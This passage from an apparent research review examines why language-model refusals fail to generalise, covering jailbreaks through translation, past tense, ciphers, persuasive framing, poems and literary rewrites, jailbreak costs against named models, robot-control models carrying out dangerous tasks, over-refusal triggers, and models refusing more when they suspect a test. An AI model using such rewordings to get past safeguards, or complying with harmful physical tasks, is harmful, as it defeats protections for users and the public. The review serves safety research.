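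However, adding languages to the training data does not always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) describes a harm detector retrained on ten languages, with 6,000 examples in each. Its score for how often it ranked a harmful input above a harmless one, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.006 across four model families. Detecting harm is a different task from refusing, but if the missing-data view were right, the retraining should have improved detection too.

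### Scale and effort

Wei and colleagues' claim about scale has held up in part. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus each answered 8.5% of harmful requests in English, but on translations the larger model answered 13.0% and the smaller 10.1%. The larger model also refused fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have been more willing to answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues found the reverse for Meta's released Llama 3.1 models in the six lower-resource European languages, with rates of 18.5% for the smaller model and 4.4% for the larger. The effect of size on the gap evidently varies between models, and size alone does not close it.

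The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 similarly found a weak link between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. Scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

That effort is uneven. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across biological misuse requests on one leading system. On another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Other kinds of harm get less protection. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

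These figures can't establish that refusals improve where developers collect data. The institute credits the progress to new methods of safety training, together with separate monitoring models and faster repair of known weaknesses. The 40-fold figure also compares only two systems, and the first was broken with a publicly known technique. Biological weapons may also be an easier category to defend, because developers can refuse more requests in categories with few legitimate uses without turning away ordinary users. The institute's best evidence for gaps in coverage is that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak, even within a category they otherwise defended.

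Newer figures differ even more between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough for all the domains tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and puts the cost above $14,000. These figures also reflect filters and monitors, so they are weak evidence of how much safety data each company has for each kind of harm.

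### From chat to robot control

Safety data are probably scarce for robot control, since developers train and test safety almost entirely in chat and virtual environments. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave five dangerous jobs for a two-armed robot to seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One job was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", with a baby doll lying near the loaf. The others sounded ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner or a black brick in water, but the can held compressed air and the brick was a lithium power bank.

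The researchers kept the models and jobs the same and changed only what the models had to do. In simulation, the models refused far more often when they only had to write about the job.

| The model's part in the job | Refusals in simulation |
|---|---|
| Write instructions for a user | 73% |
| Write its own plan as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Write code that moves the robot | 25% |
| Steer the grippers using camera images | 19% |
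| Steer the grippers with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Set the joint angles using camera images | 19% |

Results on a physical robot were similar. Six models that steered the grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that set the joint angles refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every request in text, refused none on the physical robot.

The missing-data view applies only if the models understood the danger. Often they did not, because their most common failure on the physical robot was misidentifying an object. The list of objects deals with this problem. With the list, models writing a plan refused the burner, toaster and power-bank jobs in 172 of 210 samples, while models steering the robot refused none of them.

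The models therefore had the relevant knowledge, but they may not have used it. A model complied with the burner job in 174 runs on the physical robot, and there is no mention of pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the transcripts. A model that never considers the danger has no reason to refuse. Safety examples involving robots might help, but so might anything that makes a model think through the consequences before it moves.

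GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a refusal that failed to carry over. When given the list of objects, it refused to stab the doll in every text sample, but in every simulated trial it identified the doll and attempted the stabbing. Still, stabbing a doll injures nobody, and many of the refusals on the physical robot occurred because models were unsure whether the doll was a real infant. Two Claude models showed almost the opposite pattern in text, where they agreed to every user request for instructions on the doll job. Yet models controlling the robot refused that job more than any other, which would not be expected if the problem were simply a shortage of robot data.

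Sun and colleagues used one wording for each task, ran few trials for each combination of model and task, and had a language model label the simulated runs. They add that models may refuse more when they suspect a test, so refusals could be rarer in real use. They did not have access to the companies' safety data, so the shortage of robot examples is an inference.

### Why safe behaviour may carry over less well than skill

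Wei and colleagues do not fully explain why following instructions should extend to new inputs more readily than refusing does. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose a reason in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* How to do a task safely may depend on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. A system's state x changes at each step according to x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw, where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A matrix Q defines the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for acting. Each Q has a controller that is best for random disturbances, K_unsafe(Q), and another that does as well as possible against the worst disturbances, K_safe(Q).

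What matters for learning is how sharply the best controller changes when the task changes. The Lipschitz constant, Lip(K), is the largest possible ratio of the change in K to the change in Q. If it is high, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so practice on one is less useful for the other. Under certain conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe).

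The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely certain extreme values of A, B and R line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe controller can change at least 3.3 times as sharply as the unsafe one. The theorem applies in this example up to ‖A‖ ≈ 0.26, but the factor drops below 1 once ‖A‖ exceeds 1/6, so beyond that point the result no longer shows that safety is harder. In the researchers' simulations, the safe controller changed more sharply even where the theorem did not guarantee it.

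They then trained agents to imitate teachers that either followed safety requirements or ignored them. In one experiment, a neural network steered a simulated quadcopter to a target, and the new tasks had new targets. In the other, a small Llama 3.2 model imitated GPT-5.2 on customer-management jobs in a simulated web browser. The safe version of GPT-5.2 followed rules such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The table shows the average difference between the agent's output and the teacher's, on a separate scale for each experiment.

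| Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignoring safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding banned zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, withstanding disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer management, ignoring safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer management, following safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The two customer-management agents learned the trained tasks about equally well. But on new tasks, the error of the agent with the safe teacher rose by more than half, while the other agent's error barely changed. If refusals work the same way, they would carry over less well even if a developer collected as many safety examples as ordinary ones. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough.

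It is less clear that refusals work this way. In these experiments, safety means doing a job carefully, which requires different actions for different jobs. A refusal can be the same sentence every time, and the difficult part is deciding when to use it, which the theorem does not cover. The experiments also cover only learning by imitation, and the language model had one billion weights.

### Predicting the gaps

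The missing-data view is better at suggesting repairs than at predicting failures. A developer could list the kinds of text that are common in pretraining and rare in the safety data, but the list would be enormous and many items on it would cause no trouble. For example, after Neuwinger and colleagues trained their models on 44 languages, the models refused reliably in 16 others that the new data lacked. Models can also fail without a gap in the data. Llama 3.3 70B failed most often in English, presumably the language with the most safety data.

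Wei and colleagues note that new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve, and developers cannot write safety examples for abilities they do not know about.

A January 2026 essay, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, suggests a way to manage without exact predictions. It argues that inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees. For example, a neural network that has seen forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognising one with four. Forks with two or six tines are harder, and a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below is harder still. Varied training data leave fewer inputs that are far from every example, even if the developer never finds out which inputs would otherwise have been.

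The essay recommends varying both the decisions a model must make and the details that should not affect them. It cites a 2016 project in which researchers randomly changed the walls, lighting and furniture in a flight simulator, which helped a network fly in real rooms. The equivalent for websites would be to train the model to refuse harmful requests that name many different sites, real and invented, so that it learns to ignore the name. The training data would also need harmless requests naming the same sites, to limit over-refusal.

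The results for the 16 untrained languages are good evidence for this approach. Unlike translation, however, a website's name can change the meaning of a request. The essay advises developers to include borderline cases and think carefully about how the model should classify them. Its author does not expect broader training to solve alignment and is unsure how much it would help, particularly if the added examples conflict with what the rest of training rewards.

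## The view that refusals are tied to surface wording

Some researchers attribute missed refusals more to what models learn from safety examples than to what the examples leave out. Most of these examples pair a plainly worded harmful request with a short stock refusal. A model can learn to refuse such requests from their wording alone, without using what it learned in pretraining about why they are harmful. It may then answer the same request in unfamiliar wording, even though it has the knowledge to recognise the harm.

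If refusals are tied to surface wording, more training examples of the same kind will make refusals more reliable on plain requests but do little elsewhere. Both this view and the missing-data view favour more varied training. They differ on whether the model lacks something it needs or has it but fails to use it.

### Training on stock refusals

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the pretrained version, so Meta's safety training could not affect the results, and trained it on one of two datasets. The smaller dataset had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000. GPT-4o wrote the answers, giving direct refusals to the harmful requests.

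The familiar test used 200 harmful requests in plain wording. Four other tests used forms absent from the training data: jailbreak prompts that circulate online, a supposed cipher, the past tense, and persuasive or fictional framings. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, judged each answer against the original plain request, so the altered wording could not affect the judgment. The table shows harmful-compliance rates for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns come from a repeated-sampling experiment described below.

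| Form of the request | 800 harmful examples, one answer | 5,000 harmful examples, one answer | 5,000, best of 8 answers | 5,000, best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Online jailbreak prompts | 31.5% | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Supposed cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasive framing | 84.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

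With one answer per request, the larger dataset made the model safer on plain requests but helped with only one of the four unfamiliar forms. In Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models, the larger dataset similarly reduced failures on plain requests to between 2% and 8.5%, while failures on the cipher form rose to around 90%.

These results fit the surface-wording view, with some reservations. The larger dataset did help a 70-billion-parameter Llama on two unfamiliar forms, lowering its rate from 69% to 40% in the past tense and from 86% to 72% with persuasive framing. There were only 50 persuasive requests, so the smaller model's rise from 84% to 92% amounts to four requests. The larger dataset also had a lower share of refusals, 14% versus 24%, and the extra ordinary examples may have made the models more likely to answer any request.

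### Choosing the best of many answers

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model was unable to refuse requests in the unfamiliar forms or could refuse them but usually didn't. They sampled up to 128 answers to each request and scored the best one. At 128 samples, failures on the unfamiliar forms fell by 60% on average.

They do not explain how they picked the best answer. Llama Guard labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the falling rates imply that a request counted as a failure only if none of the sampled answers was safe, which is a generous standard. If a model gives a safe answer with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one safe answer in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, 64 tries produce at least one safe answer 96% of the time, so a model that gives a harmful answer 19 times out of 20 can still do very well on this measure. NewsGuard's retries had the opposite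 effect, because a single false article was enough to count against ChatGPT.

The experiment shows that the model could still answer most of the requests safely in their unfamiliar forms, but not that it recognised the harm. Random sampling produces some answers that are safe only because they are confused, off the subject or too vague to use. Wang and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would have helped. One is whether the model also sometimes refused harmless requests in the same forms. If it did, its occasional refusals of harmful ones would be weak evidence that it recognised the harm. The other is whether the pretrained model, before any safety training, also produced at least one safe answer in 128 tries. If it did, the result would reveal little about what the training had taught.

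The rates also suggest that requests within a form differed greatly in how likely they were to get a safe answer. If every persuasive request had the same chance, the 64% failure rate at eight samples would imply a chance of about 5% per try, and only 3% of requests should still have failed at 64 samples. In fact, 32% did (16 of 50). For those requests, a refusal was nearly impossible, so it is hard to argue that the model had the right response ready.

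Because a user normally sees one answer, a developer who wanted the lower rates in practice would have to generate dozens of answers and use a guard model to choose among them, which amounts to checking the output. Wang and colleagues instead propose training models to reason about a request before refusing it.

### An upper limit on the error

To explain why refusals failed on unfamiliar forms, Wang and colleagues borrow an inequality from domain adaptation, the study of how a system trained on one distribution performs on another. In an informal version, it is

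ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ.

The term on the left is the error on the unfamiliar requests, here the harmful-compliance rate. The term ε_train is the error on requests like those in the training data, and d is the distance between the two distributions in the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes as it reads. Two requests with no words in common can be close together if the model processes them alike. The last term, λ, is the error that would remain even if the model used the best single rule available to it for both distributions.

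The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset had a test error of 92% on persuasive requests and 3.5% on plain requests. If the inequality holds, d and λ must add up to at least 88.5 percentage points. More examples of plain requests can reduce only the 3.5%.

This view and the missing-data view differ on how to reduce d in the inequality. The missing-data approach is to add new kinds of text to the training distribution, while the surface-wording approach is to change the representation so that the model processes a harmful request in much the same way however someone words it.

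Neither approach deals with λ, which can be large when the right response changes as well as the wording. This happens with requests for an article meant to please a particular site's readers. A representation that left out the site's name would be the same for the cooking site and the racist one, so no rule based on it could answer one request and refuse the other.

The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a large distance makes failure possible but not certain. Wang and colleagues did not calculate d. Instead, they plotted the model's internal activity along the few dimensions in which it varied most. Plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from the ordinary ones. Harmful requests in the unfamiliar forms lay away from that group and overlapped with the ordinary requests. The pattern was similar in all four layers they examined.

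Wang and colleagues also plotted two models whose developers had used training methods that act directly on internal activity. In both plots, every form of harmful request was separate from the ordinary requests, and neither model failed on more than 4% of requests in any form. But both models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse. Without further training, that model failed on 2% of the online jailbreak prompts, none of the cipher requests, 21% of the past-tense requests and 32% of the persuasive ones. Meta's ordinary safety training, which used more data and included preference training, carried over much better than training on 5,000 stock refusals. Wang and colleagues have good evidence that training on stock refusals alone carries over badly, but most commercial models receive more safety training than that.

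Their plots also seem to conflict with their claim that the model has the knowledge it needs. If the model represents harmful requests in unfamiliar forms the way it represents ordinary requests, it may not have detected the harm. However, a plot in a few dimensions can hide a difference in the others, and several researchers have looked for a harm signal directly.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

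At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. They call the result a direction, and they can add it to the model's activity or remove it to see what changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made one model decline to list the benefits of yoga. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later described 11 directions that produce different kinds of refusal.

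Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction might have represented harm, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining requests that models handled wrongly. At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it went on to answer resembled those of harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they resembled those of harmless requests it answered. The first position evidently reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it. Zhao and colleagues reported that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated.

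Researchers confirmed the difference between the harm direction and the refusal direction by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally said "No". Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The model's judgment of the request therefore depended on the harm direction and not on the refusal direction.

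A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to help. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to produce the words models use when refusing, and they left open whether models have any broader concept of declining. This is close to what we would expect if refusals were tied to surface wording, since training on stock refusals teaches a model to produce stock phrases.

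Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. A detector built on Qwen2's harm signal was 75% accurate on persuasive prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This suggests that guard models can also depend on familiar wording. The study of lower-resource languages described earlier also found a harm signal inside the model that did not lead to a refusal.

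But rewording can also suppress the harm signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three kinds of jailbreak prompt. One kind left the harm signal strong and suppressed the refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues had found. With the other two, the harm signal was still suppressed at the end of the prompt. It returned while the model was writing its answer, though only moderately for one of the two. By then the model had started to comply, and it usually continued.

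So a model may miss the harm in a request but recognise it while writing the response. Chua and colleagues used this finding to train models so that a harm signal at either stage also raises the refusal signal. Average harmful compliance across their jailbreak tests fell by more than three quarters in both models, and over-refusal did not rise. Because strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing reduced failures, this is some of the better evidence that a weak link causes them. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may explain some of the improvement.

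All measurements of this kind may pick up style as well as harm. Chua and colleagues derived their harm direction from 300 requests in AdvBench, a set of short harmful instructions, and 300 from a collection of ordinary chat, and the two sets differ in both respects. If part of the direction represents the style of AdvBench, a reworded request could score lower only because it no longer reads like an AdvBench instruction. A fairer set would match each harmful request with a harmless one in the same wording and genre.

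Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what the decision to refuse depends on by copying a model's internal activity from one request into a similar one that called for the opposite moral judgment. The experiment then measured how much of the effect remained when only the activity associated with moral content was copied. In Olmo 3 7B, that activity accounted for 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Including more moral content in the copied activity increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal, which seemed to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm.

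The same model's representation of moral content formed in pretraining and changed little afterwards, while its refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model. This supports the idea that safety training adds a fairly shallow control to a model that already has a good deal of knowledge. But the comparison rests on 42 pairs of requests, and the margin of error on the difference includes zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so its refusals seem to draw on much more of its knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between, with too few pairs for a firm conclusion. Any claim about what makes models in general refuse is probably too broad.

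### Literary and scholarly rewrites

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, found that GPT-4 and other models answered many ordinary rewordings of requests they had refused, and suggested that safety training relies too heavily on surface features. In the largest recent study of how style affects refusals, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues rewrote harmful requests from an established test set in five literary and scholarly styles. They tested 31 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

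Harmful compliance was 3.84% on the direct requests and 55.14% on the rewrites. Across the five styles, it ranged from 37% to 65%. The increase appeared in every category of harm, so no single subject explains it.

The models differed far more on the rewrites than on direct requests. Anthropic's models answered 16.73% of the rewrites, the lowest rate of any provider but still about 14 points above their rate on direct requests. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen models averaged around 42%, and several providers were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models did not always do better, since GPT-5.4 answered 30.2% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini answered 22.5%. These models have newer successors, whose rates may differ, but the spread shows that failure on such rewrites was avoidable in early 2026.

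Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals depend too much on familiar forms. Their test cannot establish this, because the rewrites changed more than style. As they explain, the prompts also conceal the goal and give the model another task that competes with refusing. A model could fail to refuse because the style was unfamiliar, because it concentrated on the other task, or because it could not work out the goal and so did not recognise the harm.

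A test of style alone would need literary versions that state the harmful goal openly and set no other task. If models still answered half of those, style would be the likely cause of the 51-point gap, but if they refused most of them, the likely cause would be concealment or the competing task.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. Three language models judged the answers and were told to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. The same rule applied to direct requests, but a long commentary on a strange text can be much harder to judge than a clear refusal. Galisai and colleagues do not describe testing harmless prompts in the same styles, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have got its low score partly by refusing unusual literary tasks in general.

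### Poems and prose inside one model

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, studied why poems in particular get past refusals. They gave Qwen3-14B about 1,200 harmful requests in prose and the same requests as poems. The model answered 10.44% of the prose versions and 46.92% of the poems.

One possible explanation is that the model does not recognise the form and misreads the poem. The researchers tested this by recording the model's attention, which determines how much each new token draws on each earlier one. They summarised the attention for each answer in 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. One classifier distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others predicted whether the model's answer would be safe with only about two-thirds accuracy, for both poems and prose. Always guessing "safe" would have been right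 for 53% of the poems.

The model clearly processes poems and prose differently, and the difference has little to do with whether it goes on to refuse. The high score for recognising poems is unsurprising, since punctuation alone provides much of the information. The model may still have had a harm signal despite the low score for predicting safety, because Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged attention over many tokens and layers and did not examine the internal activity in which Zhao and Chua found their signals. Sorokoletova and colleagues themselves suggest that the decision to refuse forms outside attention.

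In a smaller experiment on 30 pairs, the researchers removed poetic features such as rhyme and metre one at a time, or added them to prose. No single feature was responsible, and changing one altered the safety of the answer in about 16% of cases. The only change with a consistent effect was restoring the explicit harmful vocabulary from the prose versions, which made the model refuse.

This is the most direct evidence that refusals depend on particular words, but it comes from 30 pairs and one fairly small model with its reasoning mode turned off. Explicit words also make a request's purpose clearer, so a human reader might find some of the poems harder to judge too. If the model refuses only when the explicit words are present, it could be relying on a list of alarming terms, or it could be failing to understand the poem well enough without them. Measuring the harm signal in the poems that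 the model answered would help distinguish these explanations.

### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

If refusals depend on wording, some of that wording may be harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine users. The reason to refuse is the deception, but the request also contains the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse the request teaches it to associate those phrases with refusal too. Xue and colleagues call such phrases refusal triggers.

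To measure the effect, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. They then made rewordings that had less and less in common with the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B refused these harmless requests. The model started from a low refusal rate because most of its refusals had already been removed.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and ordinary answers |
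|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loosest rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse nearly everything. The last column, which shows results after mixed training, is more informative. All the requests were harmless, but the model refused those that resembled the harmful training examples much more often than it refused the loosest rewordings.

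Xue and colleagues then used the triggers as training data. They paired 248 of these harmless requests with ordinary answers and compared training on them with training on about 22,000 general examples. The model refused 57% of ordinary chat requests and 96% of school mathematics problems when trained with the general examples, but 21% and 1% when trained with the 248 matched ones. Harmful compliance on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and over-refusal in chat remained well above the 5% the model had shown before safety training. Still, a set of harmless examples close to the harmful ones reduced over-refusal more than a general set about 90 times larger.

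Triggers could in principle cause both over-refusal and missed harms. A model that refuses because of the phrase "Can you help me create a video" will refuse some harmless requests that contain it and may answer harmful requests that don't. If so, training the model to ignore the phrase might reduce both errors.

The experiments mostly establish the first half of this, because Xue and colleagues measured over-refusal directly but did not test whether harmful requests without the triggers were more likely to succeed. Their results on plain harmful requests look more like an ordinary trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance. When they replaced the matched harmless examples with the loosest rewordings, over-refusal in chat rose from 21% to 60% and harmful compliance fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. If both errors had a single cause, the two rates should have risen or fallen together. A fairer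 test would use harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, where a refusal based on the wrong words should be least reliable.

A website's name could become a trigger in the same way if the safety data mention the site only in harmful requests. The model might then refuse any request that names the site but still write the same harmful article for a site with a different name.

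## The view that models fall back on habits learned from each source

A website's name can also lead a model to draw on what it learned about the site. Pretraining data may include thousands of pages from a large site, from which the model learns their usual subjects, tone and layout. On this third view, safety training covers only some of the situations a model encounters, and in the others the model continues a text as its source would. Web pages rarely contain refusals to cover their own subject, so the model's continuation is rarely a refusal.

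This view differs from the missing-data and surface-wording views because it attributes the fault to pretraining rather than safety training. It suggests that developers should change or label the pretraining text.

### Inferring the source from the text

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express the idea as a formula. Suppose all the pretraining text comes from Wikipedia or Reddit, and nothing tells the model which of the two it is reading. It has to infer the source, f, from the text so far. Its prediction for the next token, x, is then a weighted average:

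p(x | text) = Σ p(x | text, f) × p(f | text), summed over the sources f.

The first factor is how likely source f is to continue with that token, and the second is how likely the text is to have come from f. Whoever writes the text controls the second factor, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit.

An invented example shows how this could weaken a refusal. A model has learned from two sources, conversations with a careful assistant and encyclopaedia articles. The assistant refuses a certain harmful request 98% of the time, and the articles never contain refusals. If the prompt makes an assistant conversation 99% likely, the model refuses 97% of the time. If a request for an article lowers that probability to 60%, the refusal rate drops to 59%, even though the model still predicts that the assistant would refuse 98% of the time.

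Safety-trained models may not work like this. A model doesn't have to choose between the two sources, because an assistant can write encyclopaedia articles and still decline the harmful ones. Models also respond to more than a text's content. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that put the same eight harmful answers in a prompt, either as the model's own earlier replies or as outside documents. The effect on the model's later answers was 30 to 32 percentage points larger when the harmful text appeared as its own replies.

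### Early source labels, and what the web contained

Source conditioning gives the model the source as an explicit input, so the model does not have to infer it. Two models from 2019, CTRL and Grover, worked this way. CTRL took a code at the start of each text, such as one for Wikipedia or for a particular Reddit forum. Grover generated news articles and could take the publisher's web address as an input.

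Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested the model CTRL with its codes for Wikipedia and for general web pages. They used an automatic classifier to score toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language. When CTRL started from the code alone, the Wikipedia code led to clearly less toxic text. Most of that difference disappeared when CTRL also had to finish a sentence from the web, given its first dozen or so words. For harmless openings, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 44% with the Wikipedia code and 50% with the web code.

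Gehman and colleagues also traced the sources of the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and of an open imitation of that data. Each collection held about eight million web pages. Reddit users had posted links to at least 3% of the pages in the open version, about 212,000, on forums that Reddit banned or restricted. The same was true of at least 63,000 pages in GPT-2's data. Among pages that appeared in both collections and had a reliability rating, at least 12% came from news sites with low or mixed reliability. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages.

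Models of that period therefore had many chances to learn from disreputable sources. The audit cannot show what GPT-2 learned from any particular site, and developers have since become more selective about the web text they train on.

### Adding web addresses to pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied source conditioning to modern web data. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the domain name. For the last 10%, they left out the domain names so that the model would also work without them. Without this last stage, the model averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when given no domain names, against 55.7 for an ordinary model.

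The main aim was to make training more efficient. The 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens of text, averaged 56.7, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. The researchers could also put an address before a prompt and see how the output changed.

A toxicity test compared 4,096 short texts generated without a prompt with texts generated after the address en.wikipedia.org. The address reduced average toxicity in both the ordinary model and the one trained with addresses, but more in the second. Even ordinary pretraining had evidently taught the model something about how Wikipedia is written.

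These prompts contained no harmful requests, so there was nothing to refuse. The result is compatible with GPT-4 being more likely to answer harmful requests when they are for Wikipedia articles, because encyclopaedias use inoffensive language but also cover dangerous subjects. A source can make a model's language less offensive without making the model more likely to refuse.

Gao and colleagues also compared 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, with the trivia site Fact Monster. They put each site's web address before questions from four tests and gave the model no worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

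| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, most of the 7.3-point gap between the sites comes from the improvement with the trivia site. With about 1,000 questions, chance could easily explain the 1.1-point drop for 4chan, although 4chan also scored below the no-address condition on the other three tests. The training data came from a collection filtered for quality, so the model may have seen little of 4chan. Giving a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is also very different from giving a harmful answer.

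The researchers also invented an address to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com. These addresses raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7 to 57.2, and the ordinary model's by 0.1. The paper's introduction reports a six-point gain on CommonsenseQA from the invented quiz site, but the detailed results show that gain for the real site, Fact Monster. A half-point gain from a single training run is weak evidence that a model can infer a site's habits from its name alone.

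Another experiment replaced each domain name with its own random string. Training was just as efficient as with the real names, so the model seems to benefit from learning which documents belong together, whatever the label means. It could then associate habits with a site even if the name reveals nothing about the site, but only if the site appeared in the training data.

### When the addresses help

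Later work found that the benefit depends on the test. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with full web addresses on 90% of the text and none on the other 10%, which was mixed in throughout. After 60 billion tokens, a model trained this way matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without them, the final scores were almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7. When Fan and colleagues tried Gao's recipe, with its address-free final stage, they found no improvement on average, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

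Labels for topic and format did not speed up training in these experiments, but they were useful for steering. The researchers could also exaggerate a label's effect. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score. If s₀ is the score without the label and s₁ the score with it, the adjusted score is

s = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀).

The label has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and a stronger effect when γ is higher. The difference s₁ − s₀ also directly measures how a label changes the model's prediction of the next word. Researchers could use it to test whether a site's address makes the first words of a refusal less likely.

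*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why prompt length matters. The researchers generated sequences of symbols from artificial grammars, with two possible sets of rules at each of five levels, giving 32 combinations. Some models saw labels for the rules in half of their training examples, and others never did. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model continued it grammatically.

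| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

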